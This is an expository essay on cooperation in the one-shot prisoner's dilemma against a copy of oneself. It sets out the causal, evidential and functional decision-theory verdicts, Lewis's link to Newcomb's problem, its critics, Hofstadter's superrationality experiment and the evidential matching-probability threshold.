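# Cooperation between agents that share a decision algorithm, and its standing in rational choice

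## The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two players who reason in the same way, and know that they do, each choose once between cooperating and defecting. Neither can affect the other's choice. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn far more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Philosophers have argued over the case since Robert Nozick described it in 1969, and the main theories of rational choice disagree about what the players should do.

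### The game and its payoffs

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma, whose players need have nothing in common, is older than the version against a copy. Writers usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this kind a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers both the same terms. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Game theorists call confessing "defecting" and staying silent "cooperating".

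A player's four possible payoffs are T (temptation) for defecting against a cooperator, R (reward) when both cooperate, P (punishment) when both defect, and S (sucker) for cooperating against a defector. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S for each player.

David Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) gives a version of the game in money that has become standard in the debate about copies. Each player sits in front of a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and may take the money or leave it. Leaving it earns her nothing directly but gives the other player a million dollars. Taking the thousand is defecting, and leaving it is cooperating. Lewis used this version to argue that the dilemma is the same problem as Newcomb's, a puzzle about a reliable predictor. One player's payoffs are as follows, and the other's mirror them.

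| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 (R) | $0 (S) |
| You defect | $1,001,000 (T) | $1,000 (P) |

Your own choice settles whether you get the thousand, and the other player's choice settles whether you get the million.

The dollars stand for utility, a number that represents where an outcome stands in an agent's preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes she likes better. For real people a second million is usually worth less than the first, but here each dollar counts the same. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the same assumption when it uses these four sums.

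One option dominates another if it pays more whatever the other player does. Defecting dominates cooperating here because it pays $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates, and $1,000 instead of $0 if the other player defects. A player can see this from the order of her own payoffs, without knowing the other player's payoffs or how likely the other player is to cooperate.

An option's expected utility is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. If you think the other player is as likely to cooperate as to defect, cooperating has an expected utility of $500,000 and defecting has one of $501,000. The gap stays at $1,000 for any other probability, as long as you use the same probability for both options. The theories disagree about whether you should do so when the other player is a copy of you.

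A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player could gain by changing her own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A player who switched to cooperating while the other defected would get nothing instead of $1,000. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain $1,000 by defecting. Each player therefore gets $999,000 less in equilibrium than if both had cooperated.

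### What the payoffs already include

Many people new to the game want to cooperate because they would feel bad about leaving the other player with nothing. The payoffs should already include that feeling, because a player's utilities represent everything she cares about in an outcome, including guilt, fairness and the other player's welfare. If she cares about the other player's money, the amounts of money in the table are not her utilities, and she may not be in a prisoner's dilemma.

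With these figures, very little sympathy is enough to remove the dilemma. Suppose each player values a dollar in the other's hands at one cent in her own. Mutual cooperation is then worth $1,010,000 to her, since she adds a hundredth of the other's million to her own. Defecting against a cooperator is still worth $1,001,000, because the other gets nothing. Cooperating against a defector is worth $10,010 instead of nothing, and mutual defection is worth only $1,010. Cooperating now dominates. A player escapes the dilemma only if she values each of the other's dollars at more than a tenth of a cent.

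The payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and $0 already include any sympathy the player has for the copy, and she still ranks the outcomes in that order, so sympathy cannot be counted again as an extra reason to cooperate. Readers who find this hard to imagine between two people can picture two players with unrelated aims, where one player's success does not affect anything the other cares about.

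Many economists follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 defined utility through behaviour. On this approach, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains, it is a tautology that agents maximise their utility, because utility is whatever an agent's conduct shows her to be pursuing. Applied strictly, this definition makes knowingly cooperating in a true prisoner's dilemma impossible rather than irrational, because a player who did so would show by her choice that the table had misdescribed her preferences. In the debate about copies, utilities therefore describe how a player ranks the outcomes before she chooses, which leaves open how a rational player chooses given that ranking.

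### The twin version

The twin prisoner's dilemma keeps the same payoffs but makes the other player a copy of the agent. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent and her twin know that they reason in the same way and reach their conclusions from the same considerations. They play once, in separate rooms, and cannot communicate.

Because the players are in separate rooms, their choices are causally independent, meaning that neither player's choice affects what the other does. They need not choose at the same moment. Lewis points out that he assumes nothing about whether they choose together or one after the other, and game theorists treat two moves as simultaneous if neither player knows the other's move when she chooses, even if the moves are months apart.

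A copy is exact if the two players can never choose differently. Only two of the four outcomes are then possible: both players get $1,000,000 or both get $1,000. An imperfect copy usually chooses as you do but may not. The word "twin" is slightly confusing because psychologists have also run prisoner's dilemmas with actual twins, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "replicas" instead. It reports that real twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but there seems to be no suggestion that they do so because of the reasoning discussed here.

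An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, so she defects. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her performing it, so she cooperates with an exact copy. Agents of the timeless family, who follow timeless, updateless or functional decision theory (TDT, UDT or FDT), evaluate the possible outputs of their decision algorithm instead of their single physical act, and they cooperate too. Two CDT agents therefore get $1,000 each, while two EDT agents or two agents of the timeless family get $1 million each. In *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, Heighn stresses that FDT agrees with EDT about the act but reaches it by very different reasoning.

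### Why there is no contract, second round or audience

In ordinary life, people often escape prisoner's dilemmas because they sign contracts, deal with each other again, or worry about their reputations. Each of these changes the payoffs or the game, so a causal agent may cooperate too. The twin version therefore rules them out.

Contracts are the simplest case. Suppose a court fines anyone who defects $2,000. Defecting against a cooperator now pays $999,000, less than the million for cooperating, and defecting against a defector loses you $1,000, while cooperating would lose you nothing. Cooperating therefore dominates, as it would with any fine above $1,000. Thomas Hobbes's case for government rests on the same logic, since a ruler who punishes promise-breakers severely enough ensures that people do better by keeping promises than by breaking them. Without the ruler, a promise is what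 game theorists call cheap talk. If you are sure your partner will keep her word, you can break yours and take $1,001,000, and she can reason the same way about you.

Letting one player move first while the other watches does not help either. Even after seeing her partner cooperate, the second player prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, so she defects. The first player foresees this and defects too. Since communication would not solve the problem for strangers, the ban on it is there to keep either copy from influencing the other.

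Repetition is more interesting, since it works without a court. Let there be a fixed chance d of another round after each one, and let the other player follow the rule that the literature calls Grim: cooperate until your partner defects, then defect for ever. If you always cooperate, you can expect R / (1 − d) in total. If you defect now, you collect T once and P in every later round, which comes to T + dP / (1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when

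d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

and with the sums in the table the right-hand side is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000, or one in a thousand. Even at a one per cent chance of meeting again, steady cooperation has an expected total of about $1,010,000 and defecting one of about $1,001,000. No likeness between the players comes into this. Each cooperates because defecting now would cause a loss later, which is exactly the kind of consideration that CDT takes into account.

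The result depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If they know that there will be exactly a hundred rounds, they have no future cooperation to protect in the hundredth, so both defect there. They then have none to protect in the ninety-ninth either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. But this argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, and certain that the other is equally certain. A slight doubt about this can make it rational for a self-interested player to cooperate for most of a long game. When Flood and Dresher showed John Nash how their two colleagues had played, he replied that a failure to defect throughout a hundred-round game was no evidence that defecting in a single round would be irrational.

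Reputation works like repetition, except that the future dealings are with other people instead of the same partner. A player has no reason to defect if they expect to lose more than $1,000 in those dealings once others hear about it.

In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), the economist Ken Binmore reports that somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks they bring a habit suited to the repeated games of everyday life, where people punish cheats, and that the habit fades as they gain experience with a new partner each time. In public-goods experiments, which have a similar structure, about 90 per cent of subjects end up contributing nothing. The behavioural economists he argues against hold that subjects care about what others receive, which would mean that the money on offer does not give the players' true payoffs. Under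 either explanation, these experiments do not test how to treat a copy in a game played once for the stated utilities.

### Two questions

Suppose now that the rooms are sealed and the payoffs are complete. Is it rational to cooperate with a copy? If so, is the likeness a reason to cooperate in its own right, or does it matter only through its effect on the player's own payoff? People often conflate these two questions because, in the standard case, anyone who thinks cooperation is rational will cooperate, whatever she thinks about the second question.

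Ines and Tom each play against an exact copy of themselves. Both cooperate and consider this rational, but for different reasons. Ines cooperates because her copy will do the same, and mutual cooperation pays her $1,000,000 while mutual defection pays $1,000. Tom cooperates because he thinks one should cooperate with those who reason as one does. Suppose now that a fault has jammed the switch in the copy's room at "cooperate", and the players know it. The copy still reasons as they do, but its reasoning no longer determines its move. Ines now defects and collects $1,001,000. Tom still cooperates, because his copy still reasons as he does, and he gives up $1,000 by doing so.

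Tom's principle must be a claim about how a rational agent should choose, beyond how much she values each outcome. It cannot be affection for his copy, since his payoffs would already include any affection. The original game does not settle whether there is a good argument for such a claim, because Ines and Tom act alike in it.

According to what may be called the by-product view, agents of the timeless family, like Ines, cooperate only because it raises their own expected utility, and give no weight to cooperation or likeness in themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares describe their FDT agent as reasoning this way. She compares a world in which both players cooperate with one in which both defect, and chooses the first because "I would be personally better off". But that is her reason within one theory, and a player could accept the theory's verdict on the standard case while also holding Tom's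 principle. This disagreement does not arise for causal decision theorists, because they reject the step that Ines and Tom share.

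## Why causal decision theory defects against a copy

Causal decision theorists can accept that your copy will do whatever you do. They deny that this is a reason to cooperate, because the two of you are in sealed rooms and your choice can't affect the copy's. Whether the copy cooperates or defects, you get a higher payoff by defecting.

### The dominance argument

With the standard sums, the argument runs as follows.

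1. Your choice has no causal effect on the copy's choice.
2. When you compare your options, you should therefore hold the copy's choice fixed, whatever it is.
3. If the copy cooperates, you get $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating.
4. If the copy defects, you get $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.
5. The copy does one or the other, so defecting pays you $1,000 more than cooperating would.
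6. You should choose the option that would pay you more, so you should defect.

People mostly dispute whether an agent that has no influence on its copy should therefore hold the copy's choice fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject the argument, describe a causal agent that starts from the thought "My action will not affect that of my twin." *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) argues against defecting but acknowledges that many specialists endorse it even against a perfect copy, citing Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, and James Joyce.

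The argument has to assume that the agent's choice does not influence the copy's, because dominance reasoning can fail without that assumption. For example, dominance reasoning would favor leaving your bicycle unlocked, since if someone is going to steal it, you will lose the lock as well, and if no one is, you will have locked it for nothing. This reasoning fails because the lock makes theft less likely.

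Causal and evidential theorists agree that dominance needs some restriction. Causal theorists apply it only where your act does not affect what you hold fixed. Evidential theorists also require that your act not be evidence about it. Your choice is evidence about a copy's choice but does not affect it, so only causal theorists apply dominance in that case.

### The expected-utility formula

An agent who follows CDT can reach the same result by calculation. She chooses the act a with the highest value of

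EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o and U(o) is the utility of each. The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It stands for stepping in and setting the act to a, while leaving alone everything that the act does not cause. A barometer shows how this differs from ordinary conditional probability. If you see the needle fall, you should expect rain. If you push the needle down with your finger, you have no more reason to expect rain than you had before.

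In the twin case, the players' shared way of reasoning is a common cause of both choices. Learning that you have cooperated is therefore evidence that the copy has cooperated, just as the needle is evidence of rain. But do(cooperate) cuts the link between your reasoning and your act, so the probability that the copy cooperates stays where it was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the quantity that a causal theorist needs as the probability that the other player would cooperate if you did. When neither player affects the other, this is just the probability that the other player cooperates. Call it q. Then

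EU(cooperate) = qR + (1 − q)S

EU(defect) = qT + (1 − q)P

EU(defect) − EU(cooperate) = q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S).

T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so the difference is positive for every q from zero to one. The difference is constant with the standard sums, but it need not be. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it is 1 + q, so the advantage of defecting ranges from 1 to 2.

Defecting stays $1,000 ahead of cooperating even if q changes while you think. Suppose you begin by leaning towards cooperation, and so are nearly certain that the copy will cooperate. You expect about $1,001,000 from defecting and about $1,000,000 from cooperating, so you change your mind. Then you realise that the copy has changed its mind too, and q drops almost to zero. Defecting is now worth only about $1,000, and cooperating is worth about nothing.

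If q is one half, the probability that an exact copy defects given do(cooperate) is also one half. Half the weight in the calculation for cooperating therefore falls on an outcome in which you cooperate and the copy defects, which the definition of an exact copy rules out. Whether that outcome should get any weight depends on what counts as a cause, and *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the twin case to illustrate subtleties in the definition of causality. If the copy's choice counted as an effect of yours, do(cooperate) would make the copy cooperate, and a causal agent would cooperate too.

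### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a one-player puzzle in which the same two ways of reasoning conflict. Nozick published it in the same 1969 paper as the twin case.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed your choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it guessed you would take that box alone. In a common version, the predictor has been right in 99 per cent of previous cases.

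| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxers argue from the predictor's record. Given that you take one box, there is a 99 per cent chance that it contains the million, so you can expect $990,000. Given that you take both, there is a 1 per cent chance of $1,001,000 and a 99 per cent chance of $1,000, for an expected $11,000. Two-boxers reply that the million is already in the box or already absent, and your choice cannot change that, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in either case.

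Nozick used Newcomb's problem to show that two respectable principles, maximising expected utility and never choosing a dominated option, can conflict. Emil Badici points out in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem* (2023) that Nozick favoured two-boxing. The conflict disappears if you calculate expected utility causally, because the million is then equally probable whichever choice you make.

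### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Newcomb's problem has the same four payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, and Lewis argued in 1979 that they are the same problem. In both, you may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and you may also receive a million, though nothing you do now affects whether you get it. The only apparent difference is that you get the million in Newcomb's problem if and only if the predictor expects you to leave the thousand, and in the prisoner's dilemma if and only if the other player leaves hers.

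Lewis closes this gap by removing inessential features of the prediction. It could be made during or after your choice, and the problem would be the same as long as you could not affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction. A computer could run some process and trigger a machine that delivers the money, without anyone forming a belief about you. The problem requires only that whether you get the million depends on a process whose result could be used to predict your choice.

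Simulation is one process that could support a prediction of your choice. Someone could build a replica of you, put it in a replica of your situation and see whether it takes the thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a scale model, or a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. But the easiest replica to find is another person in the same position as you, such as your fellow prisoner. Either prisoner's choice could therefore support a prediction of the other's, so each of you faces a Newcomb problem.

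Lewis thinks your fellow prisoner need only be a moderately reliable replica of you, because with these sums the two ways of reasoning conflict as soon as the estimated chance of a match exceeds 50.05 per cent. If the chance is lower, you should take the thousand under every theory, though he would still let people call the case a version of Newcomb's problem. Two people might also match because they are prone to the same kinds of irrationality, rather than because they are both rational.

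If Lewis is right, consistency requires people who take one box to cooperate with a close replica and people who take both boxes to defect. He takes both boxes and defects. He calls defecting "ratting" because he considers it rational, and he would rat "no matter how much alike the two partners may be". His choice does not affect whether his partner rats, and in either case he is a thousand dollars better off if he rats. This holds even if he is certain that their choices will match, because that certainty gives him no influence over his partner's choice. Lewis maintains this position even though two players who reason as he does end up poorer than two who cooperate.

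He also linked the problems to answer some philosophers who dismissed Newcomb's problem as too bizarre to teach anyone about rational choice. Prisoner's dilemmas are common, so if they are Newcomb problems, that objection fails.

Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, objects that the common dilemmas are repeated. Countries repeatedly set trade barriers and rival firms repeatedly set prices, often with the same partner. Woodward argues that in a repeated Newcomb problem, a player does better by taking only one box every time, even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. That may weaken Lewis's claim about everyday life, but it does not apply to a game played only once. Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners' Dilemmas*, adopts Lewis's model and concludes that one should take both boxes in a single game and one box if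 the game is repeated indefinitely.

When Newcomb's problem is repeated and the predictor learns from your record, leaving the thousand today helps to bring about later millions, and causal decision theory (CDT) counts that as a reason to leave it. If the predictor does not learn, the causal argument for taking both boxes applies in every round.

Woodward adds that the predictor, unlike a prisoner, has no clear ranking of the outcomes. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes a related objection. He distinguishes strategic choices, where each party must consider what the other will choose, from parametric ones, where a single agent faces a fixed environment. He calls the prisoner's dilemma strategic and Newcomb's problem parametric, arguing that the predictor in effect knows your choice, does not really choose and has no preferences over the outcomes. Badici replies that a reliable predictor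 need not know what you will do, that your act does not cause the prediction, and that someone playing a prediction game presumably prefers to be right.

The point about preferring to be right is a little strained, but Lewis does not need it. He claims that each prisoner's decision has the structure of Newcomb's problem, and the dominance argument for defecting does not depend on the other party's preferences.

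### Whether the twin case is a prisoner's dilemma

A different objection is that the case stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the players are sufficiently alike. If so, a sound argument for defecting in the prisoner's dilemma might not apply when the other player is a copy.

Binmore's *Game Theory* (2007) includes a version of this objection under the name "fallacy of the twins". As he reconstructs the fallacy, two rational people with the same problem must choose the same act, so Alice and Bob will either both cooperate or both defect. Alice prefers mutual cooperation, so she should cooperate. Binmore says this reasoning would be correct for genetically identical twins if the question were which genetically determined behaviour best promotes biological fitness, but that would be a one-player game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose independently, and he holds that if their choices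 are correlated at all, they are playing a different game.

"Independently" can mean that neither player influences the other, or that one player's choice is no evidence about the other's. The sealed rooms guarantee only the first. A game theorist who also requires the choices to be uncorrelated may refuse to call the twin case a prisoner's dilemma, but the player still has to choose, and renaming the game does not settle what she should choose. Nor does the objection obviously help the causal theorist, because if an exact copy really turned the game into one with a single player and two outcomes, that player would choose the million.

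Binmore also denies that Bob will match Alice whatever she does. He argues that only one of Bob's two acts is rational, so Bob, being rational, will choose it even if Alice does not. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that their choices will match only because both players are rational. It has less force if Bob is an exact copy of Alice, because he would then choose irrationally if she did.

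Binmore similarly argues that Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is contradictory, because no game can have Alice move after Bob, let Bob know her choice and leave her more than one choice. If the predictor is fallible, the contradiction goes away, but Binmore insists that it can never be optimal to play a strongly dominated strategy, so in that case he agrees with Lewis.

Bermúdez argued in 2013 that what makes a prisoner's dilemma a Newcomb problem would also prevent it from being a prisoner's dilemma, an objection that Badici sets out in detail. On this argument, the case is a Newcomb problem only if the players know that they are similar enough for each to serve as a simulation of the other. Otherwise a player has no reason to treat the other's choice as a prediction of her own. But a player who knows this must regard the two unequal outcomes as "to all intents and purposes impossible".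 She can then no longer believe that she is in a prisoner's dilemma, which requires four outcomes that she can take seriously.

Céspedes (2013) argues in *There are replicas and replicas* that Bermúdez's counterargument is unsound and that Lewis was right. The title comes from the passage where Lewis explains that replicas differ in kind and reliability.

Badici uses that difference to reply that Lewis needs only some process that a player's million depends on and that could support a prediction of her choice. The other player's decision is such a process even if the two players are not very similar, although the prediction may then be weak. The players must know the payoffs and the rules, and know that they are both rational and in symmetrical positions, but they need not be confident that they will make the same choice.

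Badici's reply answers Bermúdez for imperfect copies. If the matching probability is 60 per cent, a player can take all four outcomes seriously, and the causal and evidential theories still disagree about what she should do. But the reply addresses the claim that Lewis needs near-certainty. For a game against an exact copy, the part of the objection that matters is the assumption that near-certainty is incompatible with a prisoner's dilemma. Badici says only that this assumption is questionable and that he will not pursue it.

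Badici also discusses an earlier critic, Jordan Howard Sobel, who showed in 1985 that it matters why the players expect to match. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure that you will defect and, for unrelated reasons, 99 per cent sure that a stranger will. The chance that you match is then about 98 per cent. If you cooperated, the chance that she would too would still be 1 per cent, so your choice is no evidence about hers and even an evidential theorist would defect. Sobel concluded that some prisoner's dilemmas with nearly certain matching are not Newcomb problems of the same kind, though he accepted that those between psychological twins are. Badici agrees about the stranger but replies that Lewis was concerned only with players who reason alike.

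### What an exact copy could have done

If the copy is exact, each comparison in the dominance argument includes an outcome that cannot occur, in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Each player could still have done otherwise in an ordinary sense. Her switch works, nobody is restraining her, and she would have moved the switch the other way if her reasoning had ended differently. This seems enough for her to have a real choice. It does not follow that she could have done otherwise while her copy's choice stayed the same, since the two cannot act differently from each other.

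*Can you control the past?* considers two deterministic software twins that receive exactly the same inputs. It concludes that you can "control" events you have no causal interaction with, and can move another person's arm in another room just by moving your own. If that is right, you cannot hold the copy's choice fixed while varying your own, because that would mean imagining the same program producing different outputs from the same inputs. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* makes the more general objection that causal reasoning about what would have happened neglects logical constraints that are not causal.

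A causal theorist can answer that the unequal outcomes need only be conceivable. The rules of the game determine what you would receive if you defected and the copy cooperated, whether or not that can ever happen. Game theorists often reason about outcomes they do not expect. To check that mutual defection is an equilibrium, they work out what a player would get by cooperating alone, although they think no rational player would do so.

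The comparison is imperfect because an ordinary player who cooperated by mistake would produce an unequal outcome, whereas an exact copy would make the same mistake as her twin. If dominance requires the unequal outcomes to be possible, it does not apply to exact copies. The formula with do(a) has the same problem, because it gives weight to the same impossible outcomes.

But the disagreement about what to do does not require an exact copy. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a fault makes the two players choose differently. All four outcomes are now possible, so defecting dominates even on the stricter reading. Yet your expected payoff is $999,999 given that you cooperate and only about $1,001 given that you defect. A causal theorist will defect for the same reason as before, and anyone who thought it absurd to defect against an exact copy is unlikely to change their mind because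 of the fault.

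## Why evidence and symmetry favour cooperating with a copy

Evidential decision theorists cooperate with a copy because cooperating is strong evidence that the copy cooperates too. Others reach the same conclusion from symmetry. They argue that two players who face the same problem and reason equally well will arrive at the same answer, so each should ask which shared answer is better for her. If the symmetry argument works, it applies more widely, to any two rational players, even strangers.

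### The superrational argument

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the best-known version of the symmetry argument in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He called players who accept it "superrational". They reason as follows.

1. All the players are rational, and each relies on the others being so.
2. The problem has one rational answer.
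3. All the players will therefore give the same answer.
4. Each player therefore needs to compare only two outcomes: everyone cooperates, or everyone defects.
5. Each player gets more if everyone cooperates.
6. Each player should therefore cooperate.

Hofstadter compares the players to two children at opposite ends of the United States who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, though neither influences the other. If one of them first writes 49 and then corrects it, her correction changes what she expects the other child to have written, without changing his answer. Hofstadter thinks a player who switches from defecting to cooperating should revise her expectations about the other players' choices in the same way, even if their answers are already in sealed envelopes on her desk.

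Hofstadter defends the second premise by saying that a valid argument must convince every rational thinker, since otherwise reasoning would be a matter of preference. But some problems have no single answer. Two friends who want to meet at one of two equally good cafés can both reason faultlessly and still go to different ones. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a logician, thought the prisoner's dilemma was "a paradox with no rational solution", and said that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter objected that Wolf could not say "therefore" after denying that logic gives an answer. That is a fair objection to Wolf's reasoning, but it does not show that logic gives an answer.

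If a symmetric problem has a single rational answer, that answer may be a way of choosing rather than a particular act. In one of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people can each claim a billion dollars by sending a telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one of them does. They therefore all lose if they all make the same choice. Superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen face, which gives each of them a nearly 2 per cent chance of winning.

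Hofstadter checks whether randomising would help in a two-player prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. If each player independently cooperates with probability c, each expects 1 + 3c − c², which is highest when c is 1, so both should cooperate. With different payoffs, randomising can be better. If T were 10, each would expect 1 + 8c − 6c², which peaks at about 3.67 when c is two-thirds, compared with 3 from certain cooperation. Randomising helps whenever T + S is greater than 2R, but two copies can benefit only if their random choices can differ.

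The step from the third premise to the fourth is harder to defend. A causal theorist can agree that rational players all give the same answer and say that the answer is to defect. On her view, rational players never all cooperate, so the higher payoff from doing so is irrelevant to what they should do. Hofstadter's arithmetic example doesn't help him here, because a child who divides 507 by 13 does not ask which quotient she would like everyone to get. Wolfgang Spohn, in *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), makes a similar criticism of what he calls the mirror principle, which says that players in the same situation act in the same way. He agrees that cooperation can be rational but finds the argument from the principle "too quick", because mutual defection also satisfies it.

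This step is easier if the other player is an exact copy of you. The copy does what you do whether you reason well or badly, so you can rule out the unequal outcomes before you know which act is rational. You still have to assume that impossible outcomes should not affect your decision, which causal decision theory denies.

Abram Demski and others point out in a wiki entry that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. They infer from his examples the principle that in a symmetric game you should reason as if you controlled the other player's policy.

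### Twenty friends in 1983

Hofstadter also tried the game on twenty of his friends. Each had to phone in a choice of C or D without consulting anyone, and that choice counted against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* paid the winnings, which were $5, $3, $1 or $0 a game. Everyone would get $57 if all of them cooperated and $19 if all defected, while a lone defector would get $95. Hofstadter asked them to earn as much as they could for themselves and not to mind if others earned more.

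He expected a majority to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15.

Many of the defectors gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel said that "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does", so he might as well treat everything else as fixed. Hofstadter also reports some cooperators' reasons, which he thought were the wrong ones. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Another friend tossed a coin.

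Scott Buresh came closer to Hofstadter's reasoning. He assumed that the others were going through the same mental process as he was, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of them would cooperate. He calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting, and defected. Buresh treated his inclinations, but not his final decision, as evidence about the other players.

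The experiment is weak evidence about superrational players, because Hofstadter's letter did not really establish the first premise. He told his friends that they were all very bright, but not that they would all rely on reasoning alone, which he later wished he had added.

A superrational player may also have been right to defect among Hofstadter's friends. In a comment on gwern's *Hofstadter's Superrationality* (2012), a post on the forum LessWrong, orthonormal says that he would cooperate with copies of himself without hesitation. But among Hofstadter's friends, he says, he would in effect be choosing only for the players who reason about their own similarity, and he would first have to guess how many of them there were.

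Hofstadter's payoffs determine how large this group must be. Suppose n of the nineteen others will choose as you do, m others will cooperate anyway, and the rest will defect. You get 3n + 3m by cooperating and n + 5m + (19 − n − m) by defecting, so cooperating pays more if 3n is greater than 19 + m. If everyone outside the group defects, at least seven of the others must choose as you do. If six people outside it cooperate, you need at least nine. Orthonormal concludes that defecting was correct in 1983, because none of the friends reasoned this way.

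Caspar Oesterheld replies that someone who has just thought of the argument, and knows nothing about how other people approach such problems, should treat her decision as strong evidence about theirs. A player today may have read surveys and experiments on the subject, so her decision is weaker evidence. Both of them are asking how much one player's choice reveals about another's, and evidential decision theory turns that into a calculation.

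### The matching threshold

An agent who follows EDT chooses the act a with the highest value of

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o),

where P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome o given that she performs a. Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as you, whichever choice you make. Then

EU(cooperate) = pR + (1 − p)S

EU(defect) = pP + (1 − p)T.

Cooperating has the higher value if p(R − P) > (1 − p)(T − S). On the left is what you gain from cooperating if the other player matches you, and on the right is what you lose if she does the opposite. Solving for p gives

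p > (T − S) / ((T − S) + (R − P)).

With the standard sums, T − S is $1,001,000 and R − P is $999,000, which gives Lewis's figure of 0.5005. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, T − S is 5 and R − P is 2, so p must be above 5/7, or about 0.71.

| Matching probability | Cooperate, standard sums | Defect, standard sums | Cooperate, 5/3/1/0 | Defect, 5/3/1/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
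| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | $750,000 | $251,000 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A player who correctly puts the chance of a match at 60 per cent should therefore cooperate under the standard payoffs and defect under the smaller ones. The threshold is above one half in every prisoner's dilemma, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S.

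The other player may be more likely to match you when you cooperate than when you defect, or the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows for this by using a separate conditional probability for each combination of acts. With the standard payoffs, only the average of the two matching probabilities affects whether cooperating has the higher expected value. Lewis's threshold is that this average must exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million.

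With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, EDT's recommendation depends on how often the other player matches each choice, not just on the average of the two rates. If the other player matches cooperation 90 per cent of the time and defection 55 per cent of the time, you expect 2.7 from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting. If you swap the two percentages, you expect 1.65 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. The average is 72.5 per cent in both cases, but under EDT you should defect in the first and cooperate in the second.

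For the stranger in Sobel's example, the average is exactly one half, too low for an evidential theorist to cooperate.

A small doubt about whether a copy will match you gives neither of you a reason to stop cooperating. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if you are only 90 per cent sure of a match, you are still above the threshold, and you expect 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. Hofstadter worried about "reverberant doubt", in which you waver slightly, infer that the others are wavering too, and so waver more. A commenter on gwern's post concludes that any lapse from superrationality, however slight, will end in universal defection, but the threshold is a reason to doubt this.

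### Smoking and the tickle defence

Critics of EDT often argue that it confuses doing something good with receiving good news. Their standard example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. You enjoy smoking, and nothing you do now can affect whether you have the lesion. Most people think you should smoke, but EDT seems to imply that you should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion.

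Evidential decision theory (EDT) advises against smoking in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. If this is bad advice, EDT's advice to cooperate with a copy may be bad too, because the players' shared reasoning similarly causes both of their choices.

Defenders of EDT usually reply with the tickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. If the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving, or "tickle", you can notice the craving before you decide, and smoking then gives you no further evidence about whether you have the lesion.

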